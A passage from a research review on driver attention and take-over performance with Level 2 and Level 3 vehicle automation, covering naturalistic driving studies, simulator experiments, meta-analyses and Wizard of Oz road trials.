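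The assigned days still included the hard stretches, while drivers used Level 2 mostly on the easy ones. This should have exaggerated any increase at Level 2, which makes the result more reassuring. But with only 30 drivers, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Comparing whole commutes between days when automation was allowed and days when it was not would avoid the bias from road difficulty. In the example, both figures would be 11%.

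Phone use also rose over the weeks in the Utah cars, whether or not the automation was on, plausibly because drivers grew used to the borrowed car or its cameras. Researchers who film only automated driving could easily mistake such a rise for growing trust in the system. Klauer, Han and colleagues avoided this by following both modes over time, and they found different trends.

None of these methods fully accounts for drivers who switch Level 2 on in order to send a message. A larger project by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety and Virginia Tech may help. They are using recordings of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months, and plan to examine whether people activate Level 2 strategically when they are about to do something distracting or are getting drowsy. The project page, *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025), gives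 no results.

### Learning how long the car will wait

Level 2 cars give reminders meant to keep drivers supervising. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people, 12 of them men, through their first month with Autopilot in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 running software versions from 2021 and 2022. A sensor in the steering wheel detected slight turns by the driver, which the car treated as a sign of attention. Autopilot did not use the cabin's driver-facing camera for monitoring at the time.

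If the sensor detected no movement for a while, the screen showed a message and a flashing blue light. A driver could stop these alerts by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the car usually added a tone, and then more insistent ones. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

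Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 reminders. In 98% of cases they responded before the warning escalated.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Initial reminders rose by 26% and escalated warnings fell by 64%. By the fourth week, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended than they had in the first week. The warnings apparently changed drivers' behavior mainly by teaching them how long they could keep their hands off the wheel and what response would end a warning.

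More hands-free driving does not necessarily mean less attention to the road, but around the initial reminders drivers also looked away more and spent more time on other tasks in week four than in week one, both by 9 percentage points. Mueller and colleagues coded behaviour only during reminders and for ten seconds on either side, so these figures do not describe whole trips. Individuals also differed greatly, with one causing 12 of the 16 lockouts and ten of the 14 drivers having none.

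The steering sensor detected inattention poorly. About half of the initial reminders began when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. Some drivers responded by using a knee on the wheel. Reminders took up little of a journey, coming once every three miles and lasting three seconds on average, but they drew drivers' eyes to the screen. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time before an initial reminder and 56% of the time during it.

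Hand position is a weak guide to where a driver is looking. Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, found no relation between whether Autopilot drivers held the wheel and whether they looked at the road. The Volvo results fit this finding. After the update to the hands-off warnings, group C's hands-free episodes with Pilot Assist lasted about four seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for group A late in its month, yet group C did other tasks for about a third of the time. A hands-off warning can keep a driver's hands near the wheel while the driver reads or eats.

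Drivers in the Utah study also received more warnings over the weeks. Their cars came from four manufacturers, so the Tesla result is probably not specific to one brand, though most of those cars also monitored attention through the steering wheel.

Cadillac's Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways and uses a camera to check whether the driver is facing the road. In the MIT research programme that supplied the Tesla recordings, 14 people each drove a 2018 Cadillac CT6 for a month. Researchers examined 187 occasions when the system prompted the driver to take back the steering. In the ten seconds before the prompt, about 80% of drivers' glances were at the road and 8% were at their lap or the centre of the dashboard. Afterwards, glances at the road fell to 69%, while those at the instrument cluster rose from 6% to 24%, presumably because drivers wanted to know what the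 car was doing.

Drivers' gaze took about six seconds to start returning to the road. They took over the steering sooner, in 2.4 seconds on average if they had been driving hands-free and 1.8 seconds if they were already touching the wheel. Super Cruise kept steering until the driver did, so this delay was less dangerous than it would be after a sudden failure. Drivers almost stopped glancing at their laps and the centre of the dashboard, which suggests that they put other tasks aside. These results cover responses to a clear request, but drivers supervising the system also have to catch errors that come without one.

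Tesla has since added the cabin camera to its driver monitoring, and the hands-off systems now sold by other manufacturers also track the driver's eyes or head, so drivers can no longer avoid a warning just by nudging the wheel. The weekly figures from the 2020 Model 3 do not apply to a new car, but drivers may still learn in a similar way. If a camera-based system allows several seconds of looking away before it issues a warning, drivers could learn that interval and fall into a rhythm of reading, glancing up and reading again. Recording new users of camera-based monitoring for a month and coding their behavior week by week would test this.

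### Owners' accounts, crash reports and insurance claims

Surveys and interviews give drivers' reasons for their behavior. In an earlier IIHS survey cited by Mueller and colleagues, regular users of partial automation reported doing more things they are not supposed to do when it was on, and believed this was safer than doing them in manual driving. Many find attention reminders only mildly annoying but dislike lockouts much more, which may explain why the Tesla drivers tolerated extra reminders and avoided escalation. Reagan and colleagues cite interviews in which some Tesla owners admitted to defeating the steering sensor. However, people who volunteer for interviews are an unusual group. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, based on interviews with users of Autopilot and the test version of Full Self-Driving, 91% of the respondents were men and 30% were engineers.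 Owners are also unlikely to know how often or for how long they look away.

Reagan and colleagues cite several fatal crashes involving Level 2 automation in which the US National Transportation Safety Board found that driver inattention played a major part, including a collision with a lorry near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. Investigators can work out in detail what the driver and the system did before a particular crash. But they choose severe crashes, and have no comparable record of trips on which a driver looked away for just as long without consequences, or noticed an error and corrected it. Their reports therefore cannot show how common inattention is, or whether automation increases it.

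Insurance claims cover far more cars and include minor crashes. An insurer can compare models with and without a Level 2 system, but a claim does not normally record whether the system was on, and it never records where the driver was looking. Cars with Level 2 also tend to have automatic emergency braking, which lowers crash rates by itself and may make up for drivers' lapses, so fewer claims would not prove that owners supervise the system well. In 2024, Reagan and colleagues considered it unclear whether partial automation makes driving safer. They also noted that only about 4% of vehicles registered in the United States had the necessary equipment in 2022.

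Naturalistic studies can link attention to crashes directly, but so far they have recorded too few crashes to do so reliably. The 120-driver study recorded 13 crashes and near-crashes with both features on (0.18 per 1,000 miles) and seven in comparable manual driving (0.16 per 1,000 miles). With numbers this small, the true rate at Level 2 could be anywhere from less than half to almost three times the manual rate. The AAA Foundation and Virginia Tech also plan to study the role of distraction in crashes and near-crashes, and their 230 drivers could provide up to about 35 times as many months of driving as the 120-driver study.

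## Simulator experiments on non-driving tasks at Level 3

Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away from the road, so the main risk comes when they return to driving. Researchers have studied this transition mostly in simulators.

### The take-over experiment

In most of these experiments, participants practise in the simulator, switch on the automation and start a non-driving task. Some researchers assign a laboratory task, such as repeating the number heard two items earlier, because they can set its difficulty exactly. Others have participants write emails or watch a television programme of their choice, which is closer to what owners would do but varies more from person to person.

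After a period of automated driving, the car gives a take-over request. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which the request was three beeps and the message "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen. It came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. Other researchers wait ten minutes or more, which gives participants more time to lose track of the traffic.

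The takeover request starts the time budget, the time left until the car reaches something it cannot handle, such as a blocked lane or missing lane markings. Researchers then record how the driver responds. The typical times below come from early experiments, including one by Gold and others (2013), as summarised in *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) and a 2016 follow-up paper.

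| Response | How researchers measure it | Typical average |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | Camera on the driver's face | 0.7–1 s after the request |
| Hands on the wheel | Camera or steering sensor | 1.2–1.8 s |
| First action | Braking, steering or pressing a button | 2.1–4.1 s |
| Quality of the manoeuvre | Lane position, sharpness of braking and steering, crashes | Measured over the following seconds |

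The most common measure is take-over time, the time to the driver's first action. It varies a great deal with the situation. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, cite one experiment in which drivers braked for a red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, and another in which they took 19.8 seconds because the car was counting down from 60.

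Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time to respond. Gold and others found slower responses with a time budget of 7 seconds than with 5. Zhang and colleagues summarise a review of 25 studies in which average take-over times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. On average, drivers used between 38% and 51% of the available time. Take-over time partly reflects how rushed the driver is, and a slower response can be better. Another review cited by Zhang and colleagues linked longer budgets to both slower and better take-overs.

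### Where drivers look before the request

Zeeb and colleagues had 89 people use a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway while typing short texts and searching the internet on the car's central screen. The researchers analysed the minute before the last of three take-over requests, when the automation had been driving for about 26 minutes in total. Looks at the screen lasted 12.6 seconds on average, though half were shorter than about 7 seconds. Glances at the road lasted 0.6 seconds.

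For comparison, Zeeb and colleagues cite a field study in which people typed addresses while driving manually on a motorway. Their looks at the screen lasted 1.1 seconds and their glances at the road 0.8 seconds. Automation therefore seems to lengthen the looks away about elevenfold, while the glances back at the road stay roughly as short as before. The researchers had expected to find a maximum time that people would go without checking the road. They found none, but individuals differed widely, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into three groups:

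| In the last minute before the request | Rarely looked up (20 drivers) | Sometimes looked up (36) | Often looked up (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the road ahead | 1.2% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| Average look at the screen | 30.4 s | 10.6 s | 3.9 s |
| Longest time with eyes off the road | 44.4 s | 20.8 s | 8.6 s |

Two-thirds of the drivers had been in the same group seven minutes earlier, so the groups partly reflect personal habits. Age, annual mileage and experience with driver assistance did not explain which group a driver was in. Owners of Level 3 cars might look up more often than these drivers did, because the researchers had encouraged everyone to work on the tasks and nobody could get hurt in the simulator, unlike in the drives that Pipkorn and colleagues ran on public roads.

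Pardo, Gonçalves and Li (2024), in *Markov Chain Analysis of Gaze Transitions*, let participants decide how to divide their attention. Each of 46 people made three drives with about 13 minutes of automation, in a simulator that showed film of real roads. They had no other task in one drive, watched a television show on a phone in another, and in a third watched one projected semi-transparently over the road scene, like a large head-up display.

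The researchers treated gaze as a Markov chain, a model in which the next place a driver looks depends only on where the driver is looking now. For any two areas A and B, the model needs one probability:

probability of moving from A to B = (gaze shifts from A to B) ÷ (all gaze shifts away from A)

| | No task | Show on phone | Show on head-up display |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the road ahead to somewhere outside the mapped areas, such as a phone | 27.5% | 66% | 47.2% |
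| From the navigation screen back to the road ahead | 69.8% | 37.9% | 54.4% |
| Horizontal spread of gaze | 18.6° | 15.1° | 9.6° |
| Vertical spread of gaze | 6.1° | 10.9° | 3.9° |

Drivers looked down at the phone because nearly all of them held it near the steering wheel or in their lap. With the show on the head-up display, they kept their eyes in front but moved them around much less. When they looked away from the road ahead, they looked to the left side of the scene 8.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% without a task, and the figures for the right side were similar. Pardo and colleagues conclude that head-up video keeps drivers' eyes near the road but makes them less likely to check other places that matter for safety. The evidence for this is good for the sides of the road but weak for the mirrors, where the differences were not statistically significant.

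The projected show covered part of the road scene, so the eye tracker counted looks at the show as looks at the road ahead. Judged by percent road centre, these drivers would therefore seem very attentive while they were watching television. The transition probabilities avoid part of this problem because they show the missing side checks, but they don't measure how long each look lasts. A driver who checks a phone for one second at a time could have the same probabilities as one who watches it for a minute at a time.

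#### With no task at all

Drivers may look away from the road for long periods because of the automation itself or because they have something else to look at. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* by giving 34 drivers no added task. A tablet in the simulated Level 3 car displayed the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, and how well the car could perceive its surroundings.

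The tablet's share of viewing time was about 1.6 times as high in automated driving as in manual driving. The share spent looking through the windscreen was slightly higher in automated driving, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.506). Drivers looked at the speedometer about a third as much when the car controlled the speed. This result contradicts the paper's discussion section, which describes more attention to the speedometer under automation.

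Cai and colleagues describe the looks at the tablet as prolonged, but they measured the tablet's share of total time, not the length of each look. Its share of the number of fixations rose slightly more than its share of the time, so drivers probably looked at it more often rather than for longer each time. The tablet took up only a small part of their viewing time in both modes. It displayed what the car could detect, so drivers may sometimes have looked at it to supervise the automation.

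Drivers who have nothing else to do at Level 3 seem to keep watching the road much as they do when driving manually, at least for the length of an experiment. Very long glances away from the road appear when researchers give drivers a text to write or a show to watch. Owners of Level 3 cars would usually have a phone with them, so the experiments with tasks probably better predict how they would behave.

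### After the request

In the experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, the last take-over request came in an emergency. The vehicle ahead changed lanes about 50 metres before a broken-down car, and a convoy blocked the lane to the left, so participants could avoid a crash only by braking. Their car began to slow gently by itself, which left them between 4.9 and 6.6 seconds before impact.

All three groups looked at the road after about 0.7 seconds and touched the wheel after about 1.1 seconds, with no significant differences. However, drivers who had looked up more often started braking sooner. Those who had often looked up took 1.63 seconds on average, those who had sometimes looked up took 1.86, and those who had rarely looked up took 2.31. The car would have travelled roughly 19 metres in the extra time that the last group took compared with the first. Of the drivers who had rarely looked up,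 45% crashed, compared with 15% of those who had often looked up.

Zeeb and colleagues explain this with a model in which drivers move their eyes and hands almost by reflex when they hear the warning, but then have to work out what is happening. Drivers who have checked the road recently only need to update their picture of the traffic, while the others have to form a new one, which delays their decision.

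The model fits the data, but drivers chose how often to look up. People who check the road often may also be more cautious or quicker to react, and would then have braked earlier anyway. An experimenter could test this by blanking the screen for a second at set intervals for a randomly chosen half of the drivers. The crash figures are also rough because they come from about nine crashes in one group and five in another, and the comparison across all three groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

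In *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues assigned 68 of 79 participants to write an email, read a news article or watch a video on a touchscreen fixed to the dashboard. The other 11 had no task. In one take-over, the lane markings faded in a bend and a side wind then pushed the car to the left.

The time drivers took to return their hands to the wheel did not differ significantly between the groups, but with so few people the researchers could have detected only large effects. Over a third of participants did nothing within the 4 seconds they had, and the system switched itself off. Among those who acted in time, video watchers took 3.02 seconds and drivers without a task took 1.86 seconds. Judging by the percentages, this comparison includes only about seven people in each group.

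The steering results include all the drivers. In the ten seconds after taking over, drivers without a task were on average 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane, compared with 28 for those who had been reading and 29 for those who had been watching the video. An extra 8 or 9 centimetres is not dangerous in itself on a motorway, but it suggests that the readers were still catching up after taking control, even though they had not been significantly slower to take over.

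#### How long the recovery takes

Drivers can take a long time to drive normally again after they regain full control of the car. In a 2014 simulator experiment, Merat and others found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off, far longer than any time budget commonly given for a takeover.

Estimates of recovery time depend heavily on how recovery is defined. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*, treat a car as stable once its sideways deviation stays within 10% of the largest deviation since the take-over for 2.5 seconds. A driver who swerves by a metre therefore has to settle to within 10 centimetres, while one who swerves by at most 20 centimetres has to settle to within 2 centimetres and could appear to recover more slowly.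 Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which the effects of mental load lasted for up to five minutes after a take-over.

If a Level 3 car gives 10 seconds' warning before handing back control, the driver may have enough time to take the wheel but may still steer less steadily than usual when the roadworks begin. An earlier request would allow the driver to recover on an easy stretch of road, if the car can detect the problem that far ahead.

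### Which tasks slow the take-over

Results from experiments on task type often conflict. Zhang and colleagues cite two teams that found slower take-overs with tasks using the eyes and hands than with listening and thinking tasks, and a third that found no significant difference. Single experiments usually have too few participants to settle this, so Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average take-over times from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 and above. Nearly all came from simulators.

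They analysed the data in three ways. First, they compared conditions within the same study, for example with and without a phone in the hand:

D = (average take-over time with the feature) − (average take-over time without it)

They averaged D over all the studies that made the same comparison, and counted 0.5 seconds as a moderate effect and 1 second as a strong one. Because everything else in such a study stays the same, this comparison supports causal conclusions. Second, they tested whether take-over times were longer in studies with a certain feature than in studies without it. This uses more data, but studies with handheld tasks, for example, may also differ from the others in other ways, such as the time budget. Third, they fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of comparison and adjusted for the other features.

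By all three methods, take-overs were slower when drivers held a device, did a visual task, faced a less urgent situation, had not practised a take-over earlier in the experiment, or received a purely visual request or none. Age had no consistent effect. In a review, TRL (2021), a British transport research organisation, also found strong evidence that handheld devices delay take-overs, but found the effect of devices mounted on the centre console unclear. A driver holding a phone has to put it down before steering with both hands, whereas the participants in both experiments by Zeeb and colleagues used equipment fixed to the car.

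In an earlier model based on six experiments, Gold and others found only minor effects of the task's physical and mental load. All six experiments used the same scene, two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, so the larger meta-analysis is better evidence for take-overs in general. Wang and colleagues cite a newer meta-analysis by Zhang (2024), in which tasks that involved looking and thinking delayed the take-over, and tasks that also occupied the hands delayed it more.

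| Experiment | Comparison | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeeb and colleagues (2015) | Rarely against often looking up from the screen | Braked 0.68 s later | 45% against 15% crashed |
| Zeeb and colleagues (2016) | Video against no task | 1.16 s later, among those who acted in time | 9 cm further from lane centre |
| Zeeb and colleagues (2016) | News article against no task | No significant difference | 8 cm further from lane centre |
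| Wang and colleagues | Each extra point of mental load on a 21-point scale | Slower, by an amount that depended on the task | Drove 0.21 m/s more slowly afterwards |

#### Tasks that only occupy the mind

Wang and colleagues studied tasks that, like a phone call, leave the driver's eyes and hands free. In their experiment, 42 drivers each went through 21 take-overs with a 10-second budget. The drivers recalled numbers, counted backwards from 3,000 or worked out directions from a spoken description. They took longer to take over when they rated a drive as more mentally demanding. Each extra point on the rating scale added 0.07 seconds more to take-over time when they were counting backwards than when they were recalling numbers, so the gap could reach about 0.7 seconds over ten points.

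The type of task had no significant effect on steering or speed after the take-over. Drivers under higher load drove more slowly and moved sideways more gently, which the researchers interpret as caution. After 21 take-overs in about three hours, participants were well practised and possibly tired, so drivers could behave quite differently in a first take-over on a real road.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2012), in *Highly Automated Driving, Secondary Task Performance, and Driver State*, found that a conversation-like task more clearly impaired driver performance. Fifty people drove a simulated motorway manually and with automation. In parts of both drives they played Twenty Questions, guessing an animal, fruit or vegetable from yes-or-no answers. About 1,500 metres before a blocked lane, they saw a road sign with an instruction to change lanes. Without the game, drivers responded about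 equally well in both modes. They performed worst when they had to take control from the automation while playing.

When driving manually, participants slowed down more for the obstruction if they were playing, which would have given them extra time. In the automated drive, they slowed by about the same amount whether or not they were playing. People who are already driving may notice that a conversation is making driving harder and adjust, but someone who has just taken over has had no chance to notice.

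The drivers' role in this experiment was closer to Level 2 supervision than to Level 3. Merat and colleagues told participants that the system could not handle critical incidents, and the car gave no take-over request, so drivers had to keep watching for the sign. A beep from the dashboard would probably have interrupted the game more effectively than a road sign, although a mentally absorbing task might also weaken drivers' responses to sounds, a possibility researchers have examined with brain recordings.

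A non-driving task can also help drivers respond sooner. Zeeb and colleagues cite an experiment by Neubauer and others in which using a phone delayed braking in manual driving but made drivers brake sooner after automated driving. This supports the idea of underload, in which a driver with nothing to do may become drowsy. The benefit probably depends on how long and dull the drive is, and most take-over experiments are too short for participants without a task to become very sleepy.

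#### City streets and motorways

Most take-over experiments use motorways, where Level 3 systems have mainly operated. *Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (2026) compares highway and urban driving. Eighteen people took over in both settings after listening to music, watching a video or summarising the news. In the city, they took longer to take over, reported a higher workload and spread their gaze more widely. Summarising the news delayed them most, and after it they were slowest to look back at the road and least aware of the situation.

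The direction of these results is plausible and agrees with the larger studies. But even when each driver is compared with themselves, an experiment with 18 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and small experiments that do find an effect tend to overestimate it. Summarising the news also requires both reading and thinking, so the experiment cannot show which of the two caused the delay. It supports further study of cities more strongly than it supports any particular number of extra seconds a car should allow there.

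### Why a fast take-over is weak evidence of awareness

A driver can brake or grab the wheel without understanding the traffic. In the emergency that Zeeb and colleagues staged in 2015, only two of the drivers who crashed hit the broken-down car, and all the others hit vehicles in the left lane. Many had probably steered to avoid the car before noticing that a convoy filled that lane. Others may have seen the convoy and swerved anyway because they had very little time.

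The early responses are especially poor indicators of readiness. Drivers who had looked at the road for less than a second in the previous minute got their eyes and hands back into position about as fast as those who had checked it a dozen times, although one group crashed three times as often as the other. A car that treated hands on the wheel as proof of readiness could not have told the two groups apart.

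Drivers also learn to respond quickly. The drivers had already practised twice before the emergency, and in the 2016 experiment 10% took over before the last request, presumably because the car had slowed down. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained 48 new drivers in three groups (*Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*). Teaching them about the system and their responsibilities was enough to make them look at the road and take over sooner, but they steered more smoothly and took fewer long looks away only when they also practised the take-over.

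Average take-over times also hide the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that crashes tend to happen to people with unusually slow responses. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average take-over time also had a wider spread. In the 2015 experiment, drivers who rarely looked up took 2.31 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.67. If their times followed a normal curve, about one driver in 40 would need more than 3.6 seconds, and real response times usually include more very slow responses than a normal curve predicts.

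Stopping the simulation and asking participants what is on the road measures their awareness more directly than tracking their gaze or reaction time. In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) did this with people who played a game on a device while a simulated Level 4 car drove. Those who received vibrations indicating road and traffic conditions answered more questions correctly than those who did not, although they looked up at the road less often.

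Stopping to question drivers interrupts the take-over, and asking afterwards tests memory as well as awareness. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) instead combined questionnaires with eye movements to estimate drivers' awareness and spare mental capacity across nine combinations of traffic and task. It analysed separately how these estimates related to reaction time, drivers' own ratings of the take-over and objective measures of take-over quality.

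## Level 3 on real roads

To test whether drivers look away for as long on a real motorway as in a simulator, researchers need a Level 3 car, or one that passes for it, and permission to let members of the public use it in traffic. Most teams have used Wizard of Oz cars, which seem automated but are secretly driven by a person, and have observed each participant for only an hour or two.

### Why a hidden human usually does the driving

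The largest trial, L3Pilot, used real prototypes. This European research project, coordinated by Volkswagen, put about 750 people in 70 vehicles at 14 sites in seven countries, according to *Open Data Supplementing Information* (Weber, Hiller and colleagues, 2022). The cars covered 400,000 km of motorway, about half of it as a baseline.

Only some of this evidence concerns ordinary drivers. On motorways, 143 of the 481 participants were professional or safety drivers. In cities, 160 of the 177 participants were passengers and the other 17 were professionals. The carmakers wanted to keep their systems secret from one another, so the project shared summary figures for each stretch of driving instead of the recordings. The public dataset describes how the cars drove in a few situations, such as following another vehicle, and includes questionnaire answers. After the drive, participants said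 what they would do in the car if they had such a system every day, which is weaker evidence than film of what they did.

Prototypes are also hard to experiment with. Liu, Madigan and colleagues (2024), in *Drivers’ engagement in NDRTs during automated driving linked to travelling speed*, used recordings from an L3Pilot car whose automation stayed on for an average of only about two minutes at a time. A safety driver with a second steering wheel sat next to the participant, an experimenter sat behind, and another car followed. Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues (2020), in *Vehicle Automation Field Test*, say that road studies are scarce because they are complex and risky, and ran their own experiment on a closed track without traffic.

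In a Wizard of Oz car, a trained, hidden human driver can keep participants safe at full motorway speed. BMW researchers near Munich hid the driver behind a one-way mirror, while a Dutch team sat the participant in the back, facing a television that showed the road ahead. Wizards can drive for only a limited time, which is why, according to Streubel (2020), the automation in an L3Pilot Wizard of Oz experiment around Gothenburg came in separate stretches.

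### Where drivers looked in Gothenburg

Pipkorn and colleagues collected the most detailed gaze data of these studies, from 30 Volvo employees who neither worked as test drivers nor developed automated driving. A wizard in the back seat simulated the automation. Each participant drove two laps of a 30 km route with speed limits of 70 and 80 km/h. Each lap included two automated periods of four to six minutes, each ending with a take-over request. The researchers had told participants that they were not responsible for driving while the automation was on.

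The request consisted of a tone and the message "Autopilot ending" in the instrument cluster, where a red bar shrank over six seconds. To take over, the driver held down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds while two more bars in the cluster moved towards each other. A voice then said "Drive the car".

The team coded gaze from 30 seconds before each request to 30 seconds after it, and compared this with the manual laps.

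| | Automated, last 30 s before the request | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Percent road centre (median) | 41.2% | 75.4% |
| Off-road glances of 2 s or less | 62% | 98% |
| Longest off-road glance | About 5 minutes | 3.6 s |

With the automation on, drivers who looked away from the road mostly looked at something in their hands, such as a phone, or at the centre of the dashboard, where the researchers had mounted a tablet. Seven percent of their off-road glances lasted more than 20 seconds. The longest lasted almost an entire period of automated driving, so a longer period might have produced a longer glance.

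The share of long glances is probably somewhat too high. The team counted the full length of any glance that overlapped the 30-second window, and a three-minute glance is more likely to overlap a window than a one-second glance is. This hardly affects the manual figures, because all the manual glances were short. It also does not affect percent road centre, which differs by 34 percentage points between the two modes.

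Participants also varied widely around the median, with some watching the road most of the time and others barely looking at it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that trust and motion sickness may influence how willing people are to do something else.

Whether drivers have to supervise the car seems to strongly affect how long they look away from the road. In Gothenburg, 38% of off-road glances lasted more than 2 seconds. In the test-track experiment by Victor and others, in which drivers had to supervise a similarly reliable Volvo, the figure was 14.5%. The settings also differed, but the track had less traffic to watch, which should have made long glances more common there.

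### The request drew drivers' eyes away from the road

A take-over request should bring the driver's attention back to the traffic. In Gothenburg, it first had the opposite effect:

| Time after the request | Gaze on the road |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 37% |
| 1 s | 8% |
| 0–6 s (median) | 34% |
| 15–30 s (median) | 71.3% |
| Manual driving, for comparison (median) | 71.4% |

Drivers were looking at the instrument cluster. More than three-quarters of those watching the road when the tone sounded must have looked away within one second, even if everyone looking at the road after that second had also been looking at it when the tone sounded. The request therefore interrupted attentive drivers as well as those on their phones. After 75% of requests, drivers looked at the cluster at least twice within six seconds.

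Much of this probably comes from the design of the display. The message, the countdown and the confirmation that the driver had taken over all appeared in the cluster, so drivers had to look down to see how much time was left. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest showing the message on a head-up display instead, but note that drivers might read it without taking in the road behind it. A spoken request could avoid both problems, though the Gothenburg car used speech only to confirm that the mode had changed.

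The recovery time of 15 seconds is approximate, because the team chose that boundary by looking at a graph of the results. The statistics for the final comparison with manual driving are also inconsistent, because a z-value of −2.67 would give a p-value of about 0.008, not the reported 0.79. The two medians are almost identical, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point in the z-value.

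The delay matters because drivers take over before it ends. A participant who switched the automation off after six seconds was then responsible for the car for about nine seconds while still looking at the road less than usual. At 80 km/h, the car travels 200 metres in that time. Pipkorn and colleagues contrast this delay with the average take-over time of 2.7 seconds across the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled. A carmaker that relied on that average alone would expect drivers to be ready far too early.

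#### What drivers did, and in what order

*Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper by the same team, describes the take-over itself. After 72% of requests, drivers first looked at the instrument cluster, wherever they had been looking before. They then put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator, and switched the automation off. The order and timing of these actions varied from person to person. Everyone had finished within 10 seconds, which suggests that some took longer than the six-second countdown.

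Drivers' responses were more closely related to where they were looking when the request came than to how many requests they had already received. Practice also made little difference to gaze. Median percent road centre in the six seconds after the request stayed between 35% and 37% for all four requests. Before the first request it was 56.5%, and before the next three it was between 25% and 34%. This drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.25) because individuals differed so much, although it looks like growing confidence.

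Other road experiments also suggest that what drivers do before a take-over affects it. Naujoks, Purucker and colleagues (2019), in *Noncritical State Transitions During Conditionally Automated Driving on German Freeways*, used a Wizard of Oz car to compare take-overs after different non-driving tasks. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, group that experiment with the Gothenburg one and a third from Germany. In their summary, a take-over is a sequence of actions that depends on where the driver is initially looking and how physically occupied they are by the task. They also cite two Wizard of Oz studies in which people took over faster after several rides. Drivers may therefore become quicker at the physical steps without looking back at the road any sooner.

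#### Who took part, and what level it was

The participants worked for Volvo. They also believed that the person in the back could intervene, which may have encouraged them to look away for longer. All four requests came within about an hour, so the experiment did not test how drivers would behave after months of use. Owners might look at the road less as their trust grows. They might also learn to recognise the tone and no longer need to read the message.

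Pipkorn and colleagues describe their system as roughly equivalent to Level 4. A Level 4 car must be able to bring itself to safety if the driver does not respond to a take-over request. But participants were expected to respond to take-over requests, as Level 3 drivers are, so the results apply to Level 3 regardless of what the simulated system could have done by itself.

### How quickly people relax

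In *How Long Does It Take to Relax?*, the BMW team of Omozik, Yang and colleagues observed how drivers' behaviour changes during their first minutes with the automation. They recruited 41 members of the public and analysed data from 27, after excluding drives disrupted by roadworks and accidents. The disguised driver took participants along a motorway near Munich at up to 130 km/h. Participants had a two-minute introduction, then two automated sections of about nine minutes each, separated by a construction zone where they drove manually.

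Nearly all drivers started doing something other than driving, on average about four minutes after switching the automation on. The share who sat in a loose posture, with hands down and feet away from the pedals, rose from 44% to 93%. After the construction zone, most relaxed again almost immediately.

The drivers still kept checking the road. For each minute, the researchers noted each driver's longest look away. The median was zero during the introduction and peaked at only 4 seconds after about 11 minutes of automation, although one driver looked away for 52 seconds. In Gothenburg, by contrast, glances of more than 20 seconds were fairly common.

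The higher speed may have made the Munich drivers more cautious, and they also had a reason to watch because the researchers had asked them to assess the car's manoeuvres. Omozik and colleagues conclude that people become familiar with the system after about ten minutes, but a driver can be comfortable enough to read in short bursts without trusting the car enough to look away for half a minute. The looks away stopped getting longer after about 13 minutes, and the researchers think people may have grown bored with what they were doing.

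If people relax within ten minutes, many road experiments are too short to show much of their typical behaviour. *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, by Metz, Wörle and colleagues, summarises eight L3Pilot side projects, three of which followed people over repeated use of an automated motorway system. One used a simulator, one a Wizard of Oz car and one a prototype on the road. Overall, drivers got used to the system and came to trust it. In a simulator experiment by Metz and others, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, people also looked at the road less over six sessions on different days. For safety, it matters more whether this also happens on public roads than whether people report greater trust.

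### Looking up when the car changes speed

Liu and colleagues, mainly from the University of Leeds, examined when drivers look up from what they are doing. In 2020 and 2021, 79 members of the public drove a working Level 3 prototype on a 95 km stretch of motorway outside an unnamed European city. The car could drive itself at up to 110 km/h and change lanes. It requested a take-over 60 seconds before the motorway exit, or 10 seconds before an unexpected event.

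The researchers analysed 425 minutes of reading, phone use and similar tasks by 32 people who had done them for more than a minute at a time. In a quarter of those minutes, the driver did not look up at all.

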